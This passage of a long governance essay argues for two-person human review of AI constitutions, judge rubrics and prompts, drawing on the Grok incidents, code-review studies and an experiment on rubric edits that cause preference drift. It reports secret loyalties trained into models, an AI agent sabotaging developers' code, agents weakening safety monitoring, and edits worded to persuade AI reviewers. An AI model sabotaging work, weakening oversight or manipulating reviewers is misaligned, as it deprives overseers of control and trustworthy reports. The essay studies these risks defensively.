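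In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter that the company had deleted the instructions and added testing before release. In the letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, Lim also said that xAI already conducted "extensive evaluations" before any update. Those evaluations either did not cover this change or missed the problem. News From The States reports that xAI also introduced new systems to monitor the bot. In a separate letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers asked which checks xAI had put in place after promising in May that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review.

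The promise to publish the prompts is easier to check from outside. In July, Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating its public repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live. Shortly afterward, Willison's *15th July 2025* (2025) recorded some changes that xAI did publish, including an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts. It listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X.

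The updates then seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a repository-tracking site, listed the last change as six months old. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for that long, but more likely the repository had fallen behind the prompts in use. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the system prompts for its user-facing chat products.

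All three cases involved deployment prompts. Lim's letter states that the July incident involved no change to the model's parameters or training data, so deleting the instructions was enough to stop the behavior. The same mistake in a judge prompt would have been harder to notice, because nobody outside a company sees a judge's verdicts, whereas users saw Grok's posts within hours. It would also have been harder to repair, because a judge that makes 50,000 comparisons an hour would produce 800,000 labels in 16 hours.

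### Owners, emergencies and administrators

Each file needs an owner, a small group of people who understand it well enough to approve changes. A company that lets any two employees approve any edit will get approvals from whoever is free. NIST recommends including security and privacy specialists on the board that controls changes, because a change can have side effects its author did not intend. For prompt and principle files, the equivalent specialist is someone who studies how models respond to training. One possible division looks like this:

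| File | Owner | Approver from outside that group |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Team that decides how the model should behave | Safety researcher who did not draft the text |
| Rubric for medical answers | Team that works on medical questions | Person who tests the judge |
| Template and the code that assembles it | Training engineers | Person who reads the full assembled prompt |
| List of approvers and protection settings | Security team | Someone who does not report to the head of training |

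If only two people are qualified to review changes to a file, it can't change while one is on vacation, and in practice the other will look for a way around the rule. Three or four qualified people is a safer minimum.

The procedure for emergencies needs to be set before one happens. The U.S. Air Force allows its crews to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, and specifies that war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. NIST describes an *audited override*, which lets people in named roles bypass a control under conditions set in advance, while the system records what they do.

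Very few emergencies in training require new wording. If someone discovers a harmful line in a rubric during a run, the urgent step is to stop the run, and one person should be able to do that at any hour, since a pause costs money but doesn't change the model. Restarting with a different rubric should require two people. With a deployment prompt, every minute of delay exposes more users, so one person might be allowed to restore the last approved version, with a second person reviewing the decision the same day.

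Administrators are harder to constrain because someone who can change the repository's settings can switch off the second approval, insert a line, and switch it back on. Under SLSA's continuity rules, a revision from that interval does not count as protected. The training job should check this status and refuse to load such a revision. Otherwise, the lapse will be logged but won't keep the revision out of training. NIST also describes automatic responses to unauthorized changes, such as halting part of a system or alerting staff.

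The company should require two people to change the protection settings or create an account. Otherwise, an administrator could create an account for an invented employee and use it to give the second approval, because the repository only checks which account approved an edit. NIST recommends limiting and regularly reviewing who can change live systems. The reviewers would check that each approver is a real person who still needs the role.

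### Why executives should be bound

The nuclear two-person rule stops crews in missile silos from acting alone, but it doesn't bind the president. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that no one has a formal veto over a president's order to use the weapons. A company could easily create the same gap by requiring two approvals for engineers' changes and none for its chief executive's.

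After the May incident, a journalist asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk. Grok replied that Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply isn't evidence about who made the edit, but members of Congress had a similar concern about Musk's power. Jewish Insider reports that they asked, in a letter about the Pentagon's version of Grok, whether he could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it.

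The literature on *secret loyalties* makes the fullest case for requiring even senior staff to get a second person's approval. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance a particular person's or organization's interests and has concealed this from its users and overseers. Senior executives and technical leaders are well placed to do this because they have access to training systems and to versions of models that refuse no requests, and they may be able to bypass monitoring that applies to everyone else. They are also likely to keep their jobs after AI has replaced many of the people who might have noticed. Someone could create a secret loyalty by editing a constitution or rubric, so the proposed defenses include requiring several people to authorize each edit and letting many employees read the text.

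The case for requiring a second approver is stronger because such loyalties are hard to find after training. Researchers have built small models with narrow loyalties, and auditors could not reliably distinguish these from ordinary models by questioning them. On the other hand, any employee who read a constitution would notice an instruction to favor the chief executive, so a less visible bias is more plausible. Gaebler and colleagues shifted three models' political positions by changing only the weights on rubric items, which left no new wording for a reader to notice.

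Attackers could also bypass controls on these files. Some work on secret loyalties predicts that they will direct automated AI researchers to train the loyalties into a model, perhaps without touching any official document. Limiting what executives can change in prompt and principle files would do little to prevent this unless the same limits applied to training data and model weights.

The two-person rule leaves executives the authority to set a company's direction, though some may object that it interferes with their job. A chief executive can still propose a change to the constitution and argue for it, but the change must go through a review that others can see. The approver should not report to the executive who proposed the change, because a subordinate who is afraid of being fired may always defer. An executive could still replace an uncooperative approver, but that would involve more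 people and leave a record, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who needs secrecy.

The approver also needs somewhere to take a complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* scored companies from 0 to 10 on whether they had a separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members, such as a direct line to a board committee. OpenAI and Google scored 10, while Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero can also mean that the institute found no information.

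### Keeping experiments free

Researchers can reasonably object that finding a good rubric takes many attempts, and that a colleague who has to approve every small edit will slow the work and soon stop reading carefully.

A second person's approval should be required only where a text can affect a released model. NIST recommends managing development and test configurations separately from operational ones, because testing needs flexibility while live systems need stability. SLSA gives the example of a repository that protects its main and release branches and leaves its experimental branches open.

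Reviewing only the wordings chosen for release training can save a lot of time. If a team tries 200 wordings in a month and wants to use four of them, having one colleague check every wording would take 150 hours at 45 minutes per review, while having two colleagues check only the final four would take six hours. By then the author will also have experimental results, so the reviewers can consider those as well as the wording.

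Waiting for a review may cause more delay than the review itself. A ten-minute review can hold up a training run for a week if the reviewer takes a week to start it. NIST describes systems that highlight proposed changes still undecided after a set time. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the proposal should go to another reviewer and must never be treated as approved.

The mark that bars an experimental model from release should also go on everything else the experiment produces, including preference labels, generated rubrics and written answers. Otherwise, unapproved wording could reach a released model through its training data.

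It would be wiser to require two people to approve the rubric before any run above a certain cost, whatever the run's stated purpose, than to wait until release. A team will sometimes start a large run as an experiment, get excellent results, and ask to release the model. Two people could approve the rubric at that point, since its hash proves which text the run used, but if the run cost $20 million, they will be under strong pressure to find nothing wrong.

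### Whether an AI can be the second person

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, and models also draft constitutions and rubrics. If agents propose 500 rubric edits a day, a person who spends five minutes on each will need almost 42 hours to read a day's edits, so it is tempting to let another model approve them.

An organization that did so would not meet Level 4, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. Under this definition, an AI agent can't count as one of the two people, so two humans must approve its edits, whereas a trusted human's edit needs only one other person's approval. A company could avoid this by having an employee submit the agent's draft under their own name. The record would then show an author and a reviewer even if the employee had barely read the text.

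The exemption for trusted robots doesn't solve the problem. SLSA requires that no single person be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code. A program that copies files can meet that condition, but a language model's behavior also depends on its instructions and the text it reads, including the edit under review. The author of an edit might therefore include words that persuade the model to approve it.

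A model used as a reviewer may also miss faults in a rubric that the company used to train it, because it may have learned those faults. If the author and reviewer are copies of one model, they will probably miss many of the same problems, and the second approval may add as little as that of a colleague who always defers. Using a model from another company would give some protection against this.

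Agents may also interfere with the controls. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent that can edit the approval settings could weaken the two-person rule in the same way, without any plan to harm the model.

An AI may eventually be better than a person at spotting harmful edits, and it won't tire after reviewing hundreds of them. Two humans are still worth keeping because the company can hold them accountable and because one person can't change them both by altering a prompt. A model can help as an additional reader by pointing out criteria that conflict, suggesting cases in which the new wording might reward a bad answer, and holding an edit back until a person responds. If a human reviewer caught 30% of harmful edits and the model caught 40% of those the reviewer missed, together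 they would catch 58%. The human reviewer should write down a judgment before seeing the model's, since people can defer to software as easily as to colleagues.

The company also has to notice if the AI reader stops working. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, August 2026). If an AI reader helps approve edits to a rubric, the repository should hold every edit until the reader has responded. Agents can test all of the 500 edits a day in experiments and combine the few that work into proposals short enough for two people to read.

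## How often reviewers catch subtle harmful changes

Two approvals protect a rubric only if the approvers notice what is wrong with an edit. Most of the evidence on how often reviewers catch such problems comes from software, where researchers have planted flaws in code, asked developers to review it, and counted how many found them.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more of the real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist.

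False alarms matter because someone has to look into each one. Suppose colleagues propose 1,000 edits to prompt and principle files in a year, five of them harmful, and a reviewer objects to 60% of the harmful edits and 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer will hold up three harmful edits and about 100 harmless ones. After a few months, colleagues will expect any objection to be mistaken, and they may talk the reviewer out of the three correct ones. Experiments seldom reproduce this pressure because researchers usually put a flaw in every change.

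### Flaws that reviewers have seen before

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security. Each reviewer received one of two versions of the change, both of which failed to check what users typed in.

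One version of the code pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so a user could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers know this flaw, *SQL injection*, from textbooks and popular culture. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited them to look again.

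| | Text in a database command | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it at first | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Checking the input fixes both flaws, but reviewers found the familiar flaw three times as often as the other. The warning helped some people who had been thinking about other aspects of the code. It did little to help reviewers find the unchecked number, which 45 people missed even when they knew that the code contained a vulnerability. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that participants were making an effort, and some of the 45 mistook it for the vulnerability.

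A harmful rubric edit will seldom look like a textbook example, so the reviewer has to devise an attack, perhaps by writing a bad answer that the new wording would reward. The invented rubric, for example, includes the words "where the uncertainty is serious." If a user asks when to replace a car's timing belt, one answer might be "At 100,000 miles" and another "Often between 60,000 and 100,000 miles, so check the manual." A judge might decide that this uncertainty isn't serious and prefer the short answer, which could ruin the user's engine. The reviewer can then show the author this example as a specific problem with the wording.

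### Telling reviewers what to look for

Developers often think about things other than security when they review code. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured how much a simple request affects whether reviewers catch security flaws. They gave 150 people a 160-line change to a program that registers users. The change contained two flaws. An error log could include a user's password in readable form, and the program protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers learned to break long ago. One group received no instructions about security. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security flaws, and two of those groups also received a checklist.

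| Instructions | Password in the log | Outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across the two flaws, detection rose from 12% without the security instruction to 54% with it, or about four and a half times, which is a very large effect for an instruction of a sentence or two. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase, but their figure compares odds, meaning the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't. If reviewers worked independently, a company would need about 20 without the instruction to be as likely to catch the password flaw as one reviewer with it, and about four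 for the outdated algorithm.

The checklists added no significant benefit, even though the short one contained only items relevant to the change and covered both flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Still, the result suggests that a company should tell rubric reviewers what to look for before spending time on a long checklist.

One participant who missed the password flaw said they had been concentrating on the structure and readability of the code. Another, who missed the outdated algorithm, said they had assumed someone else would carry out a separate security assessment. Two approvers of a rubric could easily make that assumption about each other, so each should know which question they have to answer. The only person who found the password flaw without being instructed to consider security worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings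 about sensitive data in logs. An AI developer could similarly circulate short accounts of rubric edits that went wrong.

For a rubric, the instruction might read "Look for anything this edit could teach a model that we would not want it to learn." Nobody knows how well such an instruction would work over time. The participants read theirs once, just before a single review, but an employee who sees the same sentence above every edit for a year may stop noticing it.

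### What reviewers missed at Chromium OS

Experiments use unfamiliar code and volunteers who have no stake in it. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, looked instead at real reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They searched 404,878 review requests from 2011 to 2019 and found 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security flaw. Working backward from later bug reports, they also found 374 reviews that had let one through. The types of flaw in the two groups were very different:

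| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Calculating a value incorrectly | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Giving access to the wrong people | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

We can use these numbers to compare types of flaws, but not to estimate what share of all flaws reviewers catch, because the team collected the two groups in different ways. A reviewer can recognize a dangerous function in the line where it appears, but to notice that a program uses memory it has already released, the reviewer has to know what happens elsewhere in the code, perhaps in a file that the change doesn't touch.

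The same probably holds for rubrics. A reviewer can spot a missing "not" by reading the sentence it belongs in, but the effect of "serious" depends on how the judge interprets the word, which worked examples accompany it, and how many points the other criteria are worth.

Paul and colleagues also modeled which features of a review were associated with catching a flaw. Reviewers missed more flaws when a change touched more directories. They caught more when the review took longer and when the reviewer and author had often reviewed each other's work. A company that picks reviewers at random to prevent collusion gives up some of that familiarity, so its reviewers may catch fewer flaws.

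The number of reviewers made no significant difference after controlling for other features, and reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw. Experienced reviewers may get the hardest changes, or they may read faster because they have more to review, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, the results give little support to the idea that adding a senior third reviewer will make up for two hurried reviews.

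An older study supports keeping edits small. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. Reviewers caught common types of flaw, and larger changes were more likely to contain one.

A harmful change can get through even when a reviewer notices the problem. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a reviewer worried that some code would leak sensitive data, the developer replied that the design was deliberate, and the team dropped the concern. An objection to a rubric edit should therefore stay open until the person who raised it, or someone else independent of the edit's author, closes it.

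### Changes that someone meant to hide

The flaws in all these studies resembled ordinary mistakes. The experimenters chose common ones, and the Chromium OS developers presumably introduced theirs by accident. Charoenwet and colleagues point out that research on code review has often focused on known vulnerabilities. The detection rates therefore apply imperfectly to deliberately hidden flaws, and probably overstate how often a reviewer would catch an insider who had thought about what reviewers look for.

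The results for deliberate changes are worse. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked with an AI agent on a programming task of about five hours, and 94% failed to detect the agent's sabotage. Their feedback suggested that they reviewed its work cursorily and trusted it too much. The developers were collaborating with the agent and had no separate reviewing role, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a formal second review would fail. Their situation is closer to that of an employee who submits an agent's rubric edit under their own name.

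The researchers also added a safety monitor that warned developers. The sabotage succeeded less often, but 56% of participants still ignored the warnings and accepted the malicious code. People could also ignore warnings from an AI that reads rubric edits. An edit's author should not be able to dismiss the AI's objection alone, and whoever dismisses it should have to write down why.

AI reviewers can also be misled by how a change is described. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on about 1,000 changes that reintroduced old security flaws. A reviewer could reject a change under one description and approve identical code under another. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to mislead. The instructions did not mention security, so the reviewers worked under similar conditions to the people who found only 12% of the flaws in the human experiment.

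A reviewer can reject a harmful change without identifying the harm. For one type of memory flaw, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 cited the security problem only 30% and 20% of the time, although they rejected many more of the changes. An author who receives a complaint about style can fix the style and resubmit the change with the harmful part intact. The log for a rubric should record the reason for each rejection, and the next reviewer should see it.

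An AI reviewer's detection rate also means little without its false alarm rate. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave several models 247 files with a known flaw and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. With neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 96% of the flawed files and 88% of the repaired ones. When the team read its explanations for the flawed files, only 54% identified the actual flaw. Some of the apparent false alarms were about other real bugs, but a reviewer that objects to nearly everything gives people little help deciding which edits to read closely. Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and a company should measure both rates for the model it uses.

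### Reading the edit before its description

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested a remedy on 32 changes that brought back old flaws and that AI reviewers had approved because of misleading descriptions. When the researchers removed the descriptions and asked for new reviews, the reviewers no longer approved 16 of the changes. When the researchers also removed the code comments and commit messages from the other 16, the reviewers caught 12. The reviewers had approved the remaining four even in a plain version with no attempt at persuasion, so the remedy worked in every case where persuasion had been the problem.

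The team did not test human reviewers and expected people to find some of the descriptions suspicious. Withholding the description takes little effort, though, and people also tend to read a text differently once they know what it is supposed to mean.

A rubric reviewer eventually needs to know the author's aim, so the review can have two steps. The reviewer first sees only the old and new text and writes down what the edit will do. For "where the uncertainty is serious", that might be "Short answers will beat qualified ones on most everyday questions." The system then reveals the aim, which was to stop the chatbot hedging on trivial questions. The discussion should start with the difference between "most everyday questions" and "trivial questions". This helps an honest author as much as the company, because authors find it hard to read their own sentences without being influenced by what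 they meant.

A reviewer has to see any comment in a rubric that reaches the judge, such as "this criterion is only a tie-breaker", because it is part of the judge's instructions. Reviewers can skip comments in a program because the computer ignores them. For a rubric, the system should hide only text that the template removes before it assembles the prompt.

Melo and colleagues also recommend that reviewers list the author's claims about a change and check each against the evidence. If the author says that a rubric edit "only fixes grammar", the reviewer can ask whether any criterion now accepts an answer that it used to reject.

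### One change at a time, with the rest within reach

AI reviewers may miss more harmful changes when they review many changes together. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 208 deliberate attacks in ten software projects. Three review tools running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, caught 50–60% of the attacks when they reviewed changes one at a time, but only 16–22% when they reviewed an attack together with 24 harmless changes. The best system in the study used the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and caught 66–79% when it reviewed changes one at a time, but its performance on a large batch was not reported.

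The figures for the small model suggest that approving a month's rubric edits in one meeting is a poor way to find a harmful one, though many teams would find it convenient. The figures also apply to the occasional comparison of a rubric with its version from several months ago, which shows the reader many changes at once. The reader should therefore work through that comparison one criterion at a time.

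Reviewers who check one change at a time still benefit from seeing the rest of the project. When Wang and colleagues denied the tools access to the project's history, detection fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. A mistake at Anthropic also shows how much the surrounding material can matter. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has a record of why it took each step. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive.

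According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's own staff. The bug was at the intersection of three parts of the system and appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments obscured it, and fixed the bug on April 10. They then ran their automated reviewer on the original change again. Given all the repositories needed for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

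The test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew where it was. The result still suggests that newer models may find problems that both people and earlier models overlook, provided they can read the relevant files. In response, Anthropic gave its review tool access to more repositories. A reviewer of a rubric edit should likewise be able to open the constitution, the template, the worked examples, the judge's general instructions and the recent history, but should have only one edit to decide on.

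### What half a second revealed

The most famous recent case of a harmful change that readers missed was discovered through a measurement. In early 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power on machines running the development version of Debian, a Linux operating system. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds normally and 0.807 seconds with the compromised version of xz, a widely used compression package. Freund first suspected Debian's copy of xz, but found that someone had planted a backdoor in the official version from which Debian took it.

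One person noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should, investigated, and found a backdoor that nobody had spotted by reading the code. The discovery depended on that person knowing roughly how long a login should take and being curious about the difference. A faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A developer can make that kind of comparison for a rubric by running the judge on the same set of answers before and after an edit. If the author says the edit affects only casual questions but the verdicts on medical questions also change, someone should find out why, even if the wording looks harmless.

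Tests also miss harmful changes. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems that Claude Code's users were reporting. Those problems came from the caching bug and two other changes, one of which was a new limit on the length of replies. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Similarly, test questions about cooking and travel won't reveal how a rubric edit affects answers about drug doses.

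### What reviewers of prose do without

Software reviewers miss many flaws even though, unlike rubric reviewers, they have names for what they are looking for. Paul and colleagues could sort their 890 flaws using a public catalog of known software weaknesses, and a developer who has learned about SQL injection can recognize it in an unfamiliar program. Rubric reviewers have no catalog as detailed or long-established. A company could start its own with edits that have caused trouble, such as an exception so broad that the rule rarely applied, or a weight that made brevity count for more than accuracy. Until it has collected enough of these, its reviewers will mostly be looking for flaws that nobody has described.

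Software reviewers can also settle many disputes by running the program. Wang and colleagues included an attack in their collection only if a test program could carry it out on the altered code but not on the original. Running a program can't settle whether "Five days in the fridge" is a better answer about pesto than one that tells the user to check the label. Two sensible people may disagree about that, and if the edit reverses the judge's verdict, they may also disagree about whether the reversal is a fault or a correction.

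An engineer can usually trace a software bug by following the program's execution step by step. Anthropic's engineers eventually found that Claude Code was clearing the reasoning on every turn, and they could fix the instruction responsible. A rubric edit is harder to trace because it affects the model only through small adjustments to weights that every other criterion also adjusts. If the trained model later omits a warning about a timing belt, the weights contain no instruction that an engineer could find and trace back to the word "serious".

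## Reading an edit written in plain language

A rubric edit can look clear and sensible to anyone who reads English and still make a judge worse, so that impression isn't enough to justify approving it. The best evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who produced rubrics that read well and passed a standard test but made a judge choose worse answers on other data.

### Passing on one set of questions and failing on another

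The editor in this experiment can change only the rubric. The developer tests each new rubric on a *benchmark*, a set of comparisons with known human preferences, and accepts it if the judge agrees with people about as often as before. The developer then uses the rubric on a *target domain*, a different kind of data, assuming that the judge will do equally well there.

Ding and colleagues say that preference drift has occurred when two conditions hold. The first is that the judge agrees with the reference labels clearly less often on the target domain:

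Agr(J(· | R′), Ref; D_target) < Agr(J(· | R), Ref; D_target) − τ

The second is that agreement on the benchmark has not fallen by more than a small tolerance:

Agr(J(· | R′), Ref; D_bench) − Agr(J(· | R), Ref; D_bench) ≥ −ε

*R* is the original rubric and *R′* the altered one. *Agr* is the share of comparisons on which the judge *J* picks the same answer as the reference *Ref*, here the human labels. The margin τ is greater than zero, and the tolerance ε is zero or slightly more. With τ at 5 percentage points and ε at 1, for example, an altered rubric counts as drifting if it lowers agreement by more than 5 points on the target and by no more than 1 on the benchmark.

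The team tested four pairs of datasets, two on helpfulness and two on harmlessness, with 1,000 comparisons from each dataset. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, the main judge:

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark accuracy, original → altered | Target accuracy, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback, then real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
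| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback, then creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| Harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF, then RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Harmlessness: Anthropic's hh-rlhf, then PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

In the third row, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have recorded a two-point improvement. On the target, the judge's agreement with people fell from more than 80% of comparisons to little better than chance.

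A benchmark score can stay steady while many individual verdicts change, because newly wrong verdicts can cancel out newly right ones. If accuracy on 1,000 comparisons goes from 72.8% to 73.2%, between 4 and 540 verdicts may have flipped. A reviewer therefore learns little about what a rubric edit does from a benchmark score attached to it.

The damage occurred with more than one judge. Under the altered rubric from the third row, target accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% with Gemma-3-27B as judge and from 73.1% to 54.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The team also repeated the work with Gemma-3-12B as the main judge and tried the resulting rubrics on three judges. Target accuracy fell by 1 to 21 points in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset pair.

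Ding and colleagues selected these rubrics because they did badly on the target, so the figures show how much harm a passing rubric can do, but not how often an honest edit does harm. One comparison method is a little closer to honest editing. A model rewrote the helpfulness rubric without any information about results, and the team then picked the version that did worst on the target. Even so, accuracy fell by only 4.7 points on real-world questions and 2.9 on creative writing.

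### Why the altered rubrics looked better

The team also had an AI evaluator compare the original and altered rubrics in each of the four pairs 30 times, randomizing their order and not telling it which was which. It chose the altered rubric every time.

This is less surprising after reading the two texts. The original helpfulness rubric is a single paragraph that lists six qualities, including accuracy, depth and creativity, without ranking them. Chen and colleagues would call it holistic, since the judge weighs the qualities itself and gives one overall verdict. The altered version has headings, ranked principles, four criteria and a five-step procedure, which make it look more carefully thought out.

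The AI evaluator's instructions also favored such a text. The evaluator had to choose the better-designed rubric, and was told to consider factors such as clear priorities and avoiding a bias toward wordy answers. It was not asked which verdicts would change. Thirty runs of one model on the same two texts are also closer to one opinion repeated than to 30 opinions. Still, the comparison shows that "Is this a better rubric?" is a poor question for a reviewer, because the answer can be yes for a rubric that will do harm.

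These were also complete rewrites. A reviewer who opened the diff would have seen every line of the old rubric struck out, and would at least have read the new one closely. The experiment did not test whether people notice one altered sentence in a familiar text.

### What the wording gave away

Comparing the old and new rubrics clause by clause shows changes that a general impression misses. The original helpfulness rubric includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The rubric that failed on real-world questions has no such sentence. It instead has a warning against favoring an answer for being longer, a description of conciseness as a virtue, and an instruction to choose the more concise of two nearly equal answers. Each line is easy to defend, but together they replace a rule that treated long and short answers alike with one that favors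 short ones.

In one of the study's examples, a user asked which service to restart after suspending a Debian laptop several times, and added "Answer Short". One answer named a single service. The other suggested restarting a different set of services and perhaps the program that draws the windows. The judge preferred the fuller answer under the original rubric. Under the altered rubric it preferred the shorter one because the user had asked for brevity, and many people would agree with that verdict.

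The preference also affected users who had not asked for a short answer. In one creative writing task, a user asked how a startup founder at a party might mention that they help businesses get noticed online. The first answer gave one introduction. The second gave two, one of them more relaxed, and commented on how people talk at such events. The human label and the original rubric favored the second answer. But the judge chose the first under the altered creative writing rubric, which penalizes extra context unless the user explicitly asks for it.

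The harmlessness rubric shifted toward refusal. The original rewards an answer that sets boundaries and, where relevant, "redirects toward safer alternatives". The altered rubric with the 28-point fall treats a refusal that explains why a request is wrong as less safe than a bare refusal. Suppose someone asks how to get into a former partner's email. One answer is "I can't help with that." Another also refuses, but explains that this could be a crime and mentions where to get help if the user feels threatened. The edit changes the preferred answer from the second to the first. If the people who labeled the target data liked refusals with an explanation, this reversal could explain much of the fall, and an attentive reader could have found it without running anything.

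Other effects were harder to foresee. In the altered rubric for the fourth pair, the guideline that refusing and deflecting are safer applies only to "queries with harmful intent". The edit still changed the judge's choice on an ordinary question, though a reader would reasonably conclude from that wording that such questions were unaffected. A user had seen two people steal something from a car and asked whether to report them. One answer said that reporting them might be a good idea, and the other said that it might not be worthwhile. Under the original rubric, the judge preferred the first answer because the second could discourage people from reporting crimes. Under the altered rubric, it preferred the second because advice to report could be misused if the user wasn't certain what had happened.

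The same thing happened with "Do you cheat when playing games?" One answer said no and explained why cheating is unfair, while the other just said no. The judge switched from the explanation to the bare denial because the denial engaged less with the question. There is a clue in the rubric's opening, which says that a less helpful or more evasive answer is safer if it reduces the risk of misuse, and doesn't limit this to harmful requests. A reader who looked only at the guideline, which is carefully limited, would have missed this.

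### From verdicts to trained models

Ding and colleagues then trained small policies on the labels using direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate preference model. For each domain, the judge labeled 20,000 comparisons under the original rubric and again under the altered one. The team trained policies of about 2 and 8 billion parameters on each set of labels, had them answer 1,000 new prompts per domain, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the answers.

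If the rubric had made no difference, each 8-billion-parameter policy would have won half the comparisons. With training on target-domain labels, the policy trained under the altered rubric won 40.2% on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. With training and testing on benchmark data, it won only 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the altered rubrics had kept their accuracy on that data. The researchers' explanation is that a policy in training begins to write answers unlike those in the benchmark, so the judge's accuracy on the benchmark answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Flips that cancelled out in the benchmark score may also have contributed.

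The policies trained under the altered rubrics gave answers that resembled the judge's new preferences. Asked what physical characteristics are most attractive in a partner, the policy trained under the original harmlessness rubric replied that attractiveness is subjective, while the one trained under the altered rubric said it could not answer. In the helpfulness example, a user asked "Did you understand about Project LIV? Yes or no". The policy trained under the original rubric said yes and described a forthcoming fighting game, while the other said only "Yes." DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer reply, but a user who asked for yes or no might well prefer the shorter one.

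That example points to a problem with the reference labels. Even under the original rubric, the judge matched human choices on only 61.9% of the real-world questions, which left plenty of room for reasonable disagreement. If the labelers preferred longer answers than the developer wants, a rubric that favors brevity will lower the judge's measured accuracy even though it does what its author intended. A rubric that favors refusing to discuss attractiveness is harder to defend.

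The policies were also small by current standards, and all their training labels came from Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode turned off. A stronger judge might apply a limit such as "queries with harmful intent" more reliably. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies after helping to write the altered rubrics, an overlap the team acknowledges, but separate reward models also favored the policies trained under the original rubrics.

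### When an edit does less than it seems to

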